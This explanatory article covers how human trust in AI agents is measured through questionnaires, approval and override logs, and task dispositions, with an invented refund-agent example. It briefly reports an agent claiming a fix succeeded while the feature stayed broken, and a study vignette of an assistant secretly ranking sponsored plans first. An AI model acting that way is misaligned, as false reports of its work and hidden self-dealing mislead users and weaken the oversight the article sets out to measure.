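# Measuring human trust in AI agents: how approvals, overrides and requests for explanation are scored in evaluation

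## What is being measured when an AI agent is given a trust score?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps, such as running code or sending messages. Organisations often have a person review an agent's riskier steps, and some researchers now want to treat that person's responses as data about trust. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a parcel arrived broken. The shop's agent reads the order history, checks the returns policy and proposes a refund of $180. Before the shop pays, a clerk sees the proposal and can accept it, reject it or open the agent's reasons. The same arrangement works for an agent that proposes to delete a column from a database, though a mistake there may be much harder to undo.

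The shop records every click, and after a month it has several thousand records, which show that the clerks accepted 96% of the agent's proposals. Most of the difficulty in measuring trust lies in working out whether that figure means the clerks trust the agent. They could have accepted 96% because they read each proposal and judged nearly all of them sound, or because they stopped reading in the first week.

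Such records can enter an evaluation at several points. Developers put each version of an agent through an evaluation pipeline, a repeated sequence of tests, user studies and live monitoring. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline with four phases. Evaluators first make a baseline assessment that combines benchmark tasks with an initial study of users' trust. They then adapt their measures to the domain, run a controlled pilot in which they collect data over time, and continue measuring in ordinary operation. In a user study, the experimenter can choose the proposals and so knows which are faulty, but in live use evaluators may discover a bad refund weeks later or never.

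### Two things sold as a trust score

Several products called "trust scores" rate the agent and do not measure people at all. Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) gives the company's own assistant, Fo, a trust rate of 94% and a task completion rate of 71%. Wajo got both figures from test runs, which it scored for doing things the user never agreed to and for giving up on errands that got hard. *The Agent Trust Score* (Baba, 2026) describes a number from 0 to 100 for agents that offer their services on a marketplace. The number is based on records of the agents' behaviour and, according to the announcement, is "not a user review". Trust3 AI sells compliance, security and legal teams a "Trustscore", which TechIntelPro's *Trust3 AI Launches Trustscore for AI Agent Risk Rating* (2026) presents as a single auditable number for an agent's risk. *AGTP-TRUST*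 (Hood, 2026), a draft technical specification proposed to the internet standards body IETF, models trust scores for agents on the credit ratings of people and firms.

These are all reliability ratings, which describe the agent and not anyone's attitude toward it. A measurement of trust in the ordinary sense describes the clerk's attitude, and it can be low when the reliability rating is high, or the reverse. An agent might earn 94% on Wajo's kind of test while its reviewers reject half of what it proposes, or do badly on the test while they approve everything. A buyer who sees "trust: 94%" on a product page should ask whether the figure rates the agent or measures people's trust in it.

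Only a measurement of people's trust in an agent deserves to be called a trust score, but interpreting it requires something like a rating of the agent itself. Whether a clerk's confidence in the agent is well placed depends on how often the agent is right.

### Trust, reliance and the words around them

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the definition of trust that organisational researchers use most. It defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. This willingness depends partly on your general disposition to trust and partly on three qualities you perceive in the other party: ability, benevolence (wishing you well) and integrity (keeping to principles you find acceptable). Mayer, Davis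 and Schoorman had colleagues and managers in mind, who seem to act of their own volition, and it is open to question whether software can be benevolent.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) offers a definition of trust that fits machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or an automated system) will help one achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. Lee and See connect the two with a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Often they don't allow it, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance. Lee and See keep the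 terms separate because defining trust as the behaviour would mix in all these other influences. A click on "accept" is a behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence of the attitude that the evaluator wants to know about.

| Term | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | How well the agent in fact deserves trust for a given task | How often its proposals fit the facts and the policy |
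| Trust | A person's attitude that the agent will serve their goals where it could fail them | The clerk expects a sound proposal, knowing it might not be |
| Reliance | Letting the agent's work stand, whatever the person feels about it | The refund goes out as proposed |
| Acceptance | Letting one particular action go ahead after the agent asks or shows it | The click on "accept" |
| Adoption | Willingness to use the agent and keep using it | The clerk chooses to work with it again next month |

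People can accept an agent's proposals and rely on it without trusting it. Suppose a tired clerk has sixty proposals to review at the end of a shift, and the manager counts closed tickets. The clerk thinks the agent's work is sloppy but accepts all sixty. If the shop requires staff to use the agent, the clerk's continued use does not show adoption either. Reliance can also occur without acceptance, as when the shop lets the agent pay refunds under $20 without asking anyone.

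Mayer and colleagues note that an employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, which leaves him little risk. A clerk who knows that the finance department audits every refund on Friday is in much the same position. They also suggest that a person takes a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. An acceptance then shows only that the clerk's trust exceeded the perceived risk, which varies with the stakes. A thousand accepted refunds of $5 are weak evidence about whether the same clerk would let the agent delete a database column.

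It seems common for a person to trust an agent and still check its work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) recruited 56 people with engineering backgrounds at the Politecnico di Milano and gave each of them seven questions about short videos. After seeing an answer they believed came from an AI system, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4. They then chose what they would do on a similar task in future: refuse the AI's help, use it and verify the result, or delegate fully. When a participant's rating was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about fifteen times higher. Yet in 172 of the 217 trials with a rating of 3 or 4 (79.3%), the participant still chose to verify or refuse.

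Participants delegated fully while giving a trust rating of 2 or below in only three of the 392 trials. This is little reassurance about the tired clerk, because the session took about fifteen minutes and the task was hypothetical, so delegating saved nobody any effort. After adjustment for trust, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% with each successive question, while trust ratings showed no matching rise. This result is more consistent with the clerk's behaviour, but Chiatti and colleagues call it exploratory and cannot separate fatigue from growing familiarity with the task.

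Checking also causes problems for anyone who reuses the older measures unchanged. Mayer and colleagues recommend measuring trust with a survey and risk-taking by observing behaviour. They score monitoring in reverse, so the more you watch someone, the less risk you are counted as taking. That makes sense for colleagues, but if the shop used it as a target for its review screen, a clerk would lower the score by reading the agent's reasons before each large refund and raise it by never opening them.

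### When trust fits the agent

High trust is not good in itself, because people can rely on automation too much as well as too little. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on how people use automation named these two errors misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to failures of monitoring. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. The paper also describes abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people left in charge. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which put the controllers' potential benefits at risk.

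When an agent asks for approval, the person can make either of the same two mistakes in each decision. Over-reliance is accepting faulty work, and under-reliance is rejecting sound work. Appropriate reliance means accepting sound work and overriding faulty work, whether by rejecting it, replacing it, stopping the agent or undoing what it did.

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how closely a person's attitude of trust matches what the system can do. They plot the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. Any measurement based on this graph is likely to be less clear than the graph itself, because the axes have no units. For example, nobody can say offhand whether a rating of 4 out of 5 is too much trust for an agent that gets 93% of refunds right.

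Trust can also be calibrated on average but wrong for each kind of task. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. If an agent is right 98 times in 100 about parcels that arrived broken and 70 times in 100 about parcels that the customer says never came, a clerk with the same middling trust in both kinds of proposal will check the first too much and the second too little. If the developer then ships a version that does better on missing parcels, trust with low temporal specificity will lag behind the improvement. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about people, that the question "Do you trust them?" needs the qualification "trust them to do what?", which a single trust score for a whole agent omits.

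Even calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. A clerk may correctly believe that one proposal in twenty is wrong without knowing which one. People who are inclined to trust automation also do not always check it poorly. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. This is one condition of one experiment, and Lee and See call the result unexpected, but it is still a good reason not to infer carelessness from an attitude score.

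It is often hard for outsiders to establish the other half of the comparison, how much trust the agent deserves. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on an index of 30 agents. The developers of 25 disclose no internal safety results, and 23 have no third-party testing data. A shop that buys one of these agents will have to check for itself how often the refunds are right.

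### Where the proposal came from

*Evaluating Agentic AI Systems*, posted in August 2025 by the independent researcher Manish Shukla, proposes judging agents on five axes: capability, robustness, safety, human-centred interaction and economic impact. Shukla lists "human-in-the-loop trust scoring" among the things that future benchmarks should include, and later names the signals: "Observing when humans accept, override or request explanations informs design choices and accountability."

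Shukla's main evidence that such measurement is missing is the review by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues. They screened 138 papers on agent evaluation from January 2023 to April 2025, kept 84, and recorded whether each one contained at least one measure of a given type. Technical measures such as task success or speed appeared in 83% of the papers, safety and governance measures in 53%, and human-centred and economic measures in 30% each. Only 15% had both technical and human-centred measures, and 5% followed anything over time. Shukla reports the technical, human-centred and economic figures correctly.

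At most 30% of the papers measured anybody's trust, and the true share is probably well below that, because the review's "human-centred" category also includes usability, workload, customer satisfaction and even ratings by a language model standing in for a user. The breakdown by origin is also inconsistent. The review gives human-centred shares of 34% for academic papers and 57% for industry papers, but the total cannot be lower than both of its parts. The technical shares have the same problem, at 96% and 87% against a total of 83%. Different denominators might explain this, but the review does not say. Even if the figures needed large corrections, technical measures would still far outnumber human ones.

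The evidence that the gap does harm is weaker. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues write that diagnostic agents with 95% accuracy on benchmarks ended up in limited advisory roles because of unmeasured problems with trust and workflow. They cite a 2021 magazine article about tools for detecting covid, which are quite different from an agent that pays refunds.

Shukla's proposal also gives no formula for turning the acceptances, overrides or requests for explanation it lists into a number. Shukla says that observing them is useful for design and accountability, but does not call them measures of trust. To measure trust itself, Shukla recommends a user study in which people work with the agent and then fill in a questionnaire such as TrAAIT, which was developed for clinicians. A sequel, *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025), describes the first paper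 as mainly conceptual and adds an algorithm for detecting anomalies in an agent's logs, but it repeats the sentence about accepting, overriding and asking almost word for word, again with no formula. Questionnaires were at least an established tool, though the field had made little use of them. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found that only 18% of the human-centred measures relied on a validated instrument.

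## What can questionnaires show about trust in an agent?

The shop could ask its clerks how much they trust the refund agent. Trust is an attitude, and a person's own answer is the most direct evidence of it. The answers might even identify the tired clerk who accepts sixty proposals in a row while thinking the agent's work is sloppy, since the record of clicks doesn't show what that clerk thinks.

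An answer to a single question is hard to interpret. A clerk who gives the agent 4 out of 5 may mean that it is usually right, that it has caused no trouble so far, or just that it saves a lot of typing. Researchers therefore prefer a scale, which combines each person's ratings of several statements, called items. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that counted 30 scales for trust in technology, along with many single questions that researchers had written themselves.

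### How researchers build and check a scale

Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, go through the usual steps in building a 16-item scale for medical AI. Researchers collect candidate items from theory and from what people tell them, then ask experts and members of the public to weed out the irrelevant and confusing ones. A larger sample rates the items that are left, and the researchers use the ratings for several checks:

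- Factor analysis finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike, which indicates whether the scale measures one thing or several.
- Internal consistency is how closely the items in a group rise and fall together, and researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1.
- Test-retest reliability is how similar a person's answers are on two occasions when nothing relevant has changed.
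- Convergent validity is whether scores go along with measures of related things, such as a general tendency to trust machines.
- Predictive validity is whether scores forecast something outside the scale, such as whether people use the system.

A questionnaire's items determine what it measures as trust. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) started from 14 items, some of which concerned warmth and emotional understanding. A refund agent could score lower on such items for being curt. Online samples can also include many inattentive responses. In the pilot for the same scale, only 127 of 200 responses passed the attention checks.

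Internal consistency, measured by alpha, is the easiest of these checks to pass and probably the easiest to overinterpret. Larasati and colleagues mention an older scale for trust in computers that had an alpha above 0.94 but poor predictive validity. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* added up the answers to ten questions about AI into a trust score with an alpha of 0.84. The score did not correlate with anything else in the experiment, including how much people benefited from a face recognition system's advice, though this is a slightly unfair test because benefiting from advice is not quite the same as following it.

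### Trust and the intention to use a system

TrAAIT, the questionnaire that Shukla suggests for agents, has 20 items with five-point ratings, and clinicians can complete it in about five minutes. Its developers built it with answers from 93 physicians, nurses and other clinicians who used an AI communication application. They then tested it at a cancer centre on 73 clinicians who dictated their notes to a commercial speech-to-text application. In their model, trust comes from the credibility of the information, the perceived value of the application and its reliability. Trust explained 56% of the variance in clinicians' willingness to adopt the application, which the developers call acceptance, and 36% of the variance in their stance towards AI in general. The strength of the links varied with the clinician's age, time spent using the application and the organisation's assurances.

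For a psychological questionnaire, 56% is a lot, but part of it may come from the survey's design. The clinicians reported their trust and their willingness in the same survey, so anyone who tends to give high ratings raised both. The model also includes perceived value as a component of trust, and finding an application valuable is close to wanting to use it. Because the developers surveyed each clinician only once, the data cannot establish whether trust led to willingness or whether clinicians already committed to the tool came to trust it.

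A communication tool and a dictation tool are also quite different from an agent. A doctor mostly wants credible, accurate text from dictation software. A clerk has other concerns about the refund agent, such as whether it will stay within its permissions and whether anyone can undo its mistakes. Validating TrAAIT on these two tools does not show whether it measures such concerns.

The most widely used scale, the Trust in Automation Scale, is older and more general. Jian and colleagues published it in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, of which five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable". *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) used the same 12 statements but replaced "the system" with "this AI agent". The new wording fits well enough, but changing the wording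 does not validate the scale for agents.

McGrath and colleagues did validate it for AI more broadly. They had 270 Americans read a short story about a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or an assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. The system had performed well in half the stories and badly in the other half. In the bad phone story, the reader had taken the assistant's top suggestion and then spent six months in a contract with poor reception and too little data. Another 270 people read stories that varied the system's integrity instead, with a flight-booking app replacing the medical one. In the bad phone story of this set, the assistant had put sponsored plans at the top of its list without telling the reader.

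Trust scores for the good and bad stories differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 large. Any usable scale should pass this test, because the stories leave little doubt about which assistant deserves more trust. A developer comparing two versions of an agent that get 93% and 95% of refunds right needs a much more sensitive instrument, and these experiments don't show whether the scale would detect that difference.

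Participants also said whether they would follow the system's recommendation. Using mainly the story each person had read, McGrath and colleagues could explain between 32% and 64% of the variance in these intentions. Adding the trust scores raised this to between 70% and 88%. But participants formed these intentions after reading a paragraph and had no real recommendation to follow or refuse. McGrath and colleagues call for tests against actual behaviour.

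The item "I am familiar with the system" may be a problem when the scale is used over time. Its correlation with the rest of the scale was only 0.33 to 0.39, by far the weakest of the 12 items. A clerk can become familiar with a bad agent, and if that rating rises from 1 to 7 over a year while the others stay the same, the clerk's trust score rises by half a point.

McGrath and colleagues also made a short form from three of the best-performing items, which cover how confident people are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In two further experiments, with 182 and 180 people and only the phone-plan assistant, short-form scores for good and bad stories differed by 2.1 standard deviations for performance and 1.9 for integrity, compared with 1.6 and 1.8 on the full scale. None of the three items mentions integrity, so the shop could not tell from a falling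 score whether its clerks think the agent is incompetent or serving somebody else's interests.

Scores from the two forms are not interchangeable either. The assistant that performed badly averaged 3.45 on the full scale and 2.66 on the short one. A team that changed forms between versions of an agent could easily mistake the change of form for a loss of trust.

### How well ratings predict what people do

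The numbers are much lower when researchers compare ratings with behaviour. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for a new scale in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. They argue that most existing scales measure perceived trustworthiness, or what people think of a system's qualities, and miss the attitude of trust itself. Their ten items are about a specific piece of advice. Five express trust ("I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice") and five express distrust ("I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account"). A language model wrote 60 candidate items, software cut these to 28 on statistical grounds, and ten human experts then removed another 18.

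To test the scale, Kopka and colleagues gave each of 385 people in the UK one patient's case and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait. The participants then read advice from an AI model, chose again and filled in the scale. For 146 of them, the advice contradicted their first choice. Among these participants, switching choices correlated at 0.35 with the scale's trust items, −0.19 with its distrust items, 0.24 with the Trust in Automation Scale and 0.07 with a measure of general propensity to trust technology.

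The trust items explained about 12% of the variance in switching, which is the square of the correlation between the two. Kopka and colleagues conclude that a scale made for a particular use predicts behaviour better than a general one. They may well be right, but with 146 participants, the plausible range for the new scale's correlation (0.20 to 0.49) overlaps most of the range for the old one's (0.09 to 0.39). Participants also rated their trust after deciding whether to follow the advice, so those who had followed it had a reason to say they felt positive about relying on it.

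The case for measuring distrust separately is mixed. A two-factor model fitted the answers better than a one-factor model, and Kopka and colleagues point out that an explanation might reduce distrust without increasing trust. But the two sets of items correlated at −0.79, so a person's trust score largely predicts their distrust score. For the refund agent, TAIGHA's more useful idea is probably to ask about one proposal instead of the whole agent.

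Other experiments give both higher and lower figures. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people answered general-knowledge questions and could change their answers after seeing advice. Those who changed more answers reported more trust at the end. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* measured how far AI advice moved dermatologists' judgements. The broadest evidence comes from Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, which averages the correlations from published experiments on automation.

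| Source | What people rated | What they did | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* | Trust in the model on this task | Changed answers to match advice | 0.58 | 34% |
| Kopka and colleagues | Trust in this piece of advice | Switched to the advised level of care | 0.35 | 12% |
| Kopka and colleagues | Trust in Automation Scale | The same | 0.24 | 6% |
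| *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* | Trust in the system | Moved their judgement towards the advice | 0.24 | 6% |
| Patton | Trust, on various scales | Used or agreed with automation | 0.15 (average) | 2% |

The results behind Patton's average range from −0.23 to 0.71, and the 0.71 comes from an experiment with six people. The experiments mostly concern older kinds of automation, so the average may not carry over to language models. It is still a strong reason not to use trust ratings to predict reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reach the same conclusion and add that making automation more reliable raised people's trust ratings twice as fast as it raised their reliance. A developer who ships a better agent could therefore see questionnaire scores rise substantially while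 the clerks work much as before.

Ratings may be more informative about how closely people monitor automation. Patton also averaged the correlations between trust and how much people looked at the automation, and got −0.31, so people who trusted it more tended to look at it less. This average comes from only two experiments, one with 35 people and one with six. If it holds up, a rise in rated trust could be a sign that the shop's clerks are monitoring the agent less.

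Even where trust predicts reliance, that reliance may not be appropriate. The people in the general-knowledge experiment reversed 58% of the answers that the advice contradicted, but their accuracy barely rose, from 62.7% to 63.1%. The dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to adopt its advice when it was right and they were wrong, but less likely to stand by a correct judgement when the system was wrong. The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variance in these two tendencies, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, most of which also collected ratings of some kind. They conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Only two of the 22 studies used participants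 with relevant expertise.

Chiatti and colleagues' delegation study found a fifteenfold rise in the odds of stronger delegation, which seems to point the other way. One reason is that they compared each person with themselves. Most of the other correlations compare different people, and one clerk may give a 3 where another would give a 4 for the same level of trust. The plausible range for the fifteenfold figure is also wide, from about 7 to 31.

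If few people delegate to begin with, an odds ratio of 15 can still leave delegation a minority choice. Participants chose full delegation in 2% of the trials where they rated their trust at 2, in 12% of those rated 3 and in 42% of those rated 4, the maximum, so most answers kept the human in control even at the highest rating.

Participants also only said they would delegate, without actually doing so, and their choice had no effect on the next question. The option of verifying the result could mean anything from a quick glance to working out the answer from scratch. Stated preferences can be completely unrelated to behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people preferred the AI's advice, yet neither the AI nor the human adviser changed what people did when their choices had incentives attached.

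### When to ask

A questionnaire given before first use mostly measures attitudes people already have, and it predicts little about how they will treat the agent. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found a correlation of 0.22 between people's propensity to trust AI systems and their later trust in the one they used, but no significant correlation between that propensity and reliance. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, a general tendency to trust other people was mostly unrelated to trust in the AI system.

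A trust score taken before an interaction can serve as a baseline if the later questions are about the same thing. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) asked people about AI in general before a session with a chatbot, and about that chatbot afterwards. Average trust rose from 3.57 to 3.85, and the paper takes this as a sign that the interaction increased trust. But people could easily think better of one polite chatbot than of AI as a whole without having changed their minds about either.

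Researchers usually give the full 12-item scale after a task, because giving it during the task would interrupt the work. By then people have something definite to judge, but a single score doesn't show how their trust changed along the way. A clerk who approved a bad refund at ten and caught another at four will give one score at five, which may depend mostly on what happened at four. Clerks who gave up on the agent at lunchtime may not complete the scale at all.

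Evaluators have to ask repeatedly to follow trust as it changes, which is why the three-item form exists. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked for a single trust rating from 0 to 10 after every decision. Their participants worked through 30 science questions or medical cases with a simulated AI assistant. The rating after one problem was related to what people did on the next. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, against 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, against 40% otherwise.

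Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between the rating and the rate of switching to the assistant's answer, but these are not comparable with the figures in the table. They pooled all the decisions made at each level of trust and correlated the averages, which removes most of the variation between people and between decisions. Their participants also learned the right answer after every problem, just before giving the rating. A clerk may never find out that a refund was wrong, so the clerk's ratings could stay high through a long run of mistakes.

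Asking after every decision would also be a nuisance in real work and might change the behaviour the evaluator wants to observe. Chiatti and colleagues recommend asking only before a task, at a few fixed checkpoints and after failures the experimenter has arranged. The shop could give its clerks the three items once a week and after a known error. Srinivasan and Thomason tried estimating trust from features of the interaction instead of asking, but none of their methods accurately identified when trust was high or low.

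## Which user actions should be logged, and what do logs from real agents show?

Besides questionnaires, the shop has a log of what the clerks do with each proposal, which takes none of their time to collect. The log shows reliance, not trust itself, and what an evaluator can learn from it depends on which actions the software records and which total the evaluator divides their counts by.

The table lists the events worth recording, with a denominator for each, because 50 rejections in a month would be alarming out of 60 proposals but unremarkable out of 5,000. A turn is one stretch of agent work, which ends when the agent finishes or asks something, or when the user stops it.

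| Event | What to record | Rate and denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The action, the answer, and whether a person or a saved rule gave it | Approvals out of prompts that a person answered |
| Plan | Whether the person approved it unchanged, edited it or rejected it | Each outcome out of plans shown |
| Interruption | The moment, and what the person did or typed next | Interrupted turns out of all turns, or interruptions per hour of agent work |
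| Change of autonomy setting | The old setting, the new one and who changed it | Sessions in each setting out of all sessions |
| Later reversal | Which earlier action someone undid, when and why | Actions reversed within, say, 30 days, out of completed actions at least 30 days old |
| Question | Whether the person wanted to understand or was objecting | Actions that drew a question out of actions the person could have asked about |
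| Time spent | Seconds between the prompt and the answer | Median over prompts that a person answered |

The choice of denominator can change the result. Counting interruptions per turn gives equal weight to a 45-second turn and a 45-minute turn, although the user has far more chances to step in during the longer one. Refunds issued yesterday don't belong in a reversal rate yet, because nobody has had time to find the faults. Time spent is also ambiguous, since a user whose prompt stayed open for ten minutes may have been reading it carefully or may have been away from the desk.

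Approval and interruption rates from different products are rarely comparable. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval systems on six dimensions, including what the user approves, what triggers a prompt and which answers the user can give. The coding tool Gemini CLI has a restricted mode that asks before every action, while Codex asks when the agent wants to go beyond a protected area of the computer. Two users could trust these agents equally and still have very different approval rates. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode lead to at least one interruption, by which it means the product interrupting the user, not the user interrupting the agent.

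Users express many reactions to an agent in messages, which a log of clicks would miss. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which the user points out that the agent overlooked an available data field, and another in which the agent reports a successful fix and the user replies with a screenshot of the feature still broken. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) sorts each user's next message into types that include corrected, objected, questioned, asked to understand and reverted. It separates questions that express doubt from requests to understand, which matters because "Why did you refund that?" could be either. But someone has to label the messages, so the counts include the labeller's mistakes.

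Reversals can also be misleading. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits, the saved versions of a project. Some of the other 56% was probably draft code that nobody meant to keep, so it would be wrong to count it all as overridden.

### What one coding agent records

Anthropic publishes a list of the events that customers can collect from its coding agent, Claude Code. For each permission decision, Claude Code can log the tool involved, the decision (accept or reject) and the decision's source. Two of the sources are automatic: a setting or saved rule, and a script the customer has installed. The other four are user actions at a prompt: approving, approving and asking not to see the prompt again, refusing, and dismissing the prompt without answering.

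Counting every "accept" in a log as a human approval overcounts approvals, because a user who chooses "don't ask again" makes one decision that may produce hundreds of later accepts. In ordinary interactive sessions, Claude Code labels these later accepts as automatic, so an analyst can remove them. But when another program runs Claude Code, the later accepts have the same label as the user's original choice.

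The logs also group some distinct events under one label. Dismissing a prompt counts as a rejection, even if the user only wanted it out of the way. When a user approves a file edit, the same label covers permission for that edit alone and permission for the rest of the session. Before one software update, some technical failures were logged as user rejections, so a customer's rejection rate could have fallen after the update without any change in users' behaviour.

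Claude Code can also log each change of permission mode and, if the customer turns on an optional feature, how long each action waited for an answer. An identifier links each decision to the result of that action. Another optional setting adds the identifier of each commit the agent makes. The logs don't record changes that other people later make to the code, but the commit identifiers would help an analyst look for those changes.

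### What became of the agent's work

Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, proposes recording the fate of each piece of work as well as the clicks. *Adoption Telemetry* is mainly about measuring how far a workforce has taken up AI, and it counts things such as active weeks and successful tasks. Young argues that these counts are not enough when people review an agent's work, and suggests giving each task one of five dispositions:

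- The agent completed it without review.
- A person reviewed and accepted it.
- A person overrode it because they preferred their own answer.
- The agent escalated it to a person, as its designers intended.
- Someone or something abandoned it partway.

Which of these outcomes is a good sign depends on the system. The shop wants a clerk to check a $180 refund, so "reviewed and accepted" is the good outcome, and "completed without review" may mean that someone bypassed the check. The shop has decided that checking refunds under $20 isn't worth a clerk's time, so the agent should complete those alone, and a clerk who reviews every one is doing work the agent was supposed to save. A dashboard that combined the two kinds of refund would be impossible to interpret, so each record should include the rule that applied at the time.

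Young describes four patterns that would be misread from usage counts alone. A team may call on the agent constantly and get good work from it but override nearly all of it, so usage looks healthy even though people delegate nothing. Another team's agent may escalate every difficult task because its permissions are too narrow, which looks like shallow use by the staff. A team that has delegated successfully may call on the agent less and less while the agent completes most of the work alone, which would look like decline on a usage chart. Young worries most about rubber-stamping, in which the agent completes a lot of work alone and people review less and less of it. This team would get the best score because it has no overrides and few escalations.

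Successful delegation and rubber-stamping would be hard to tell apart, because in both the agent does a lot of unreviewed work and people are less and less involved. The important difference is whether the work is sound, which the dispositions don't record. "Reviewed and accepted" has a similar weakness, because a tired clerk's sixty clicks would all count as reviews unless the log also included some evidence that the clerk had looked at anything.

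Overrides are the hardest user action to log. A click on "reject" is easy to record, but people often override an agent later and somewhere else. A clerk may accept a refund and then correct the amount in the payment system, or a colleague may cancel it later. To count either change as an override, the software has to link it to the agent's earlier work, and Young notes that production systems often don't record that link.

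This is one reason Young has specified the dispositions but not implemented them. The other is that nobody has published typical rates for comparison. Vendors of customer-service agents report that their agents resolve between 40% and 85% of cases alone and escalate between 2% and 26%, but Young regards these figures as marketing claims with inconsistent definitions.

Young also wants such measurements to cover teams and never individuals, since scoring each person would turn the instrument into surveillance and make people less willing to use the agent honestly. This seems right for managers' reports, but it limits research, because team averages don't show whether a particular person has started to check less.

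### A session worked through

The following invented log covers half an hour of one clerk's Monday.

| Time | Refund | What happens | Disposition on Monday evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A, $12 | The agent pays it under the rule for refunds below $20 | Completed unreviewed |
| 9:02 | B, $60 | The clerk accepts after 4 seconds | Reviewed and accepted |
| 9:05 | C, $180 | The clerk opens the agent's reasons and accepts after 50 seconds | Reviewed and accepted |
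| 9:09 | D, $90 | The clerk rejects after 12 seconds and pays $45 instead | Overridden |
| 9:12 | E, $150 | The clerk interrupts to add a missing order number, then accepts the proposal after 20 seconds | Reviewed and accepted |
| 9:20 | | The clerk raises the limit for automatic payment from $20 to $100 | |
| 9:21 | F, $75 | The agent pays it under the new limit | Completed unreviewed |
| 9:24 | G, $40 | The agent pays it under the new limit | Completed unreviewed |
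| 9:30 | H, $300 | The agent passes it to a manager, as the policy requires | Escalated |

The clerk answered four prompts and accepted three proposals, an approval rate of 75%. Counting the three automatic payments as approvals raises the rate to six out of seven, or 86%. There was one interruption in nine turns (refund E took two turns). The clerk opened the reasons for one of the four proposals, and the median answer took 16 seconds.

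By Monday evening, the clerk had overridden one of eight refunds. On Thursday, someone in the finance department cancels refund F in the payment system. The override rate doubles to two in eight, but only if the payment record can be linked to the agent's log. If the record has just a name and an amount, F may stay in the log as a success. The reason for the reversal also matters. If the customer found the missing parcel on Wednesday, the refund was sound when the agent paid it, and the reversal shouldn't count against the agent.

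Two of the clerk's actions would be easy to misread. The clerk interrupted the agent to supply an order number it needed, which could be mistaken for a sign of distrust. The clerk may also have raised the limit because they were tired of prompts rather than because they trusted the agent.

### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced Claude Code users auto-approved the agent's actions more often but also interrupted it more often. In sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 prior sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

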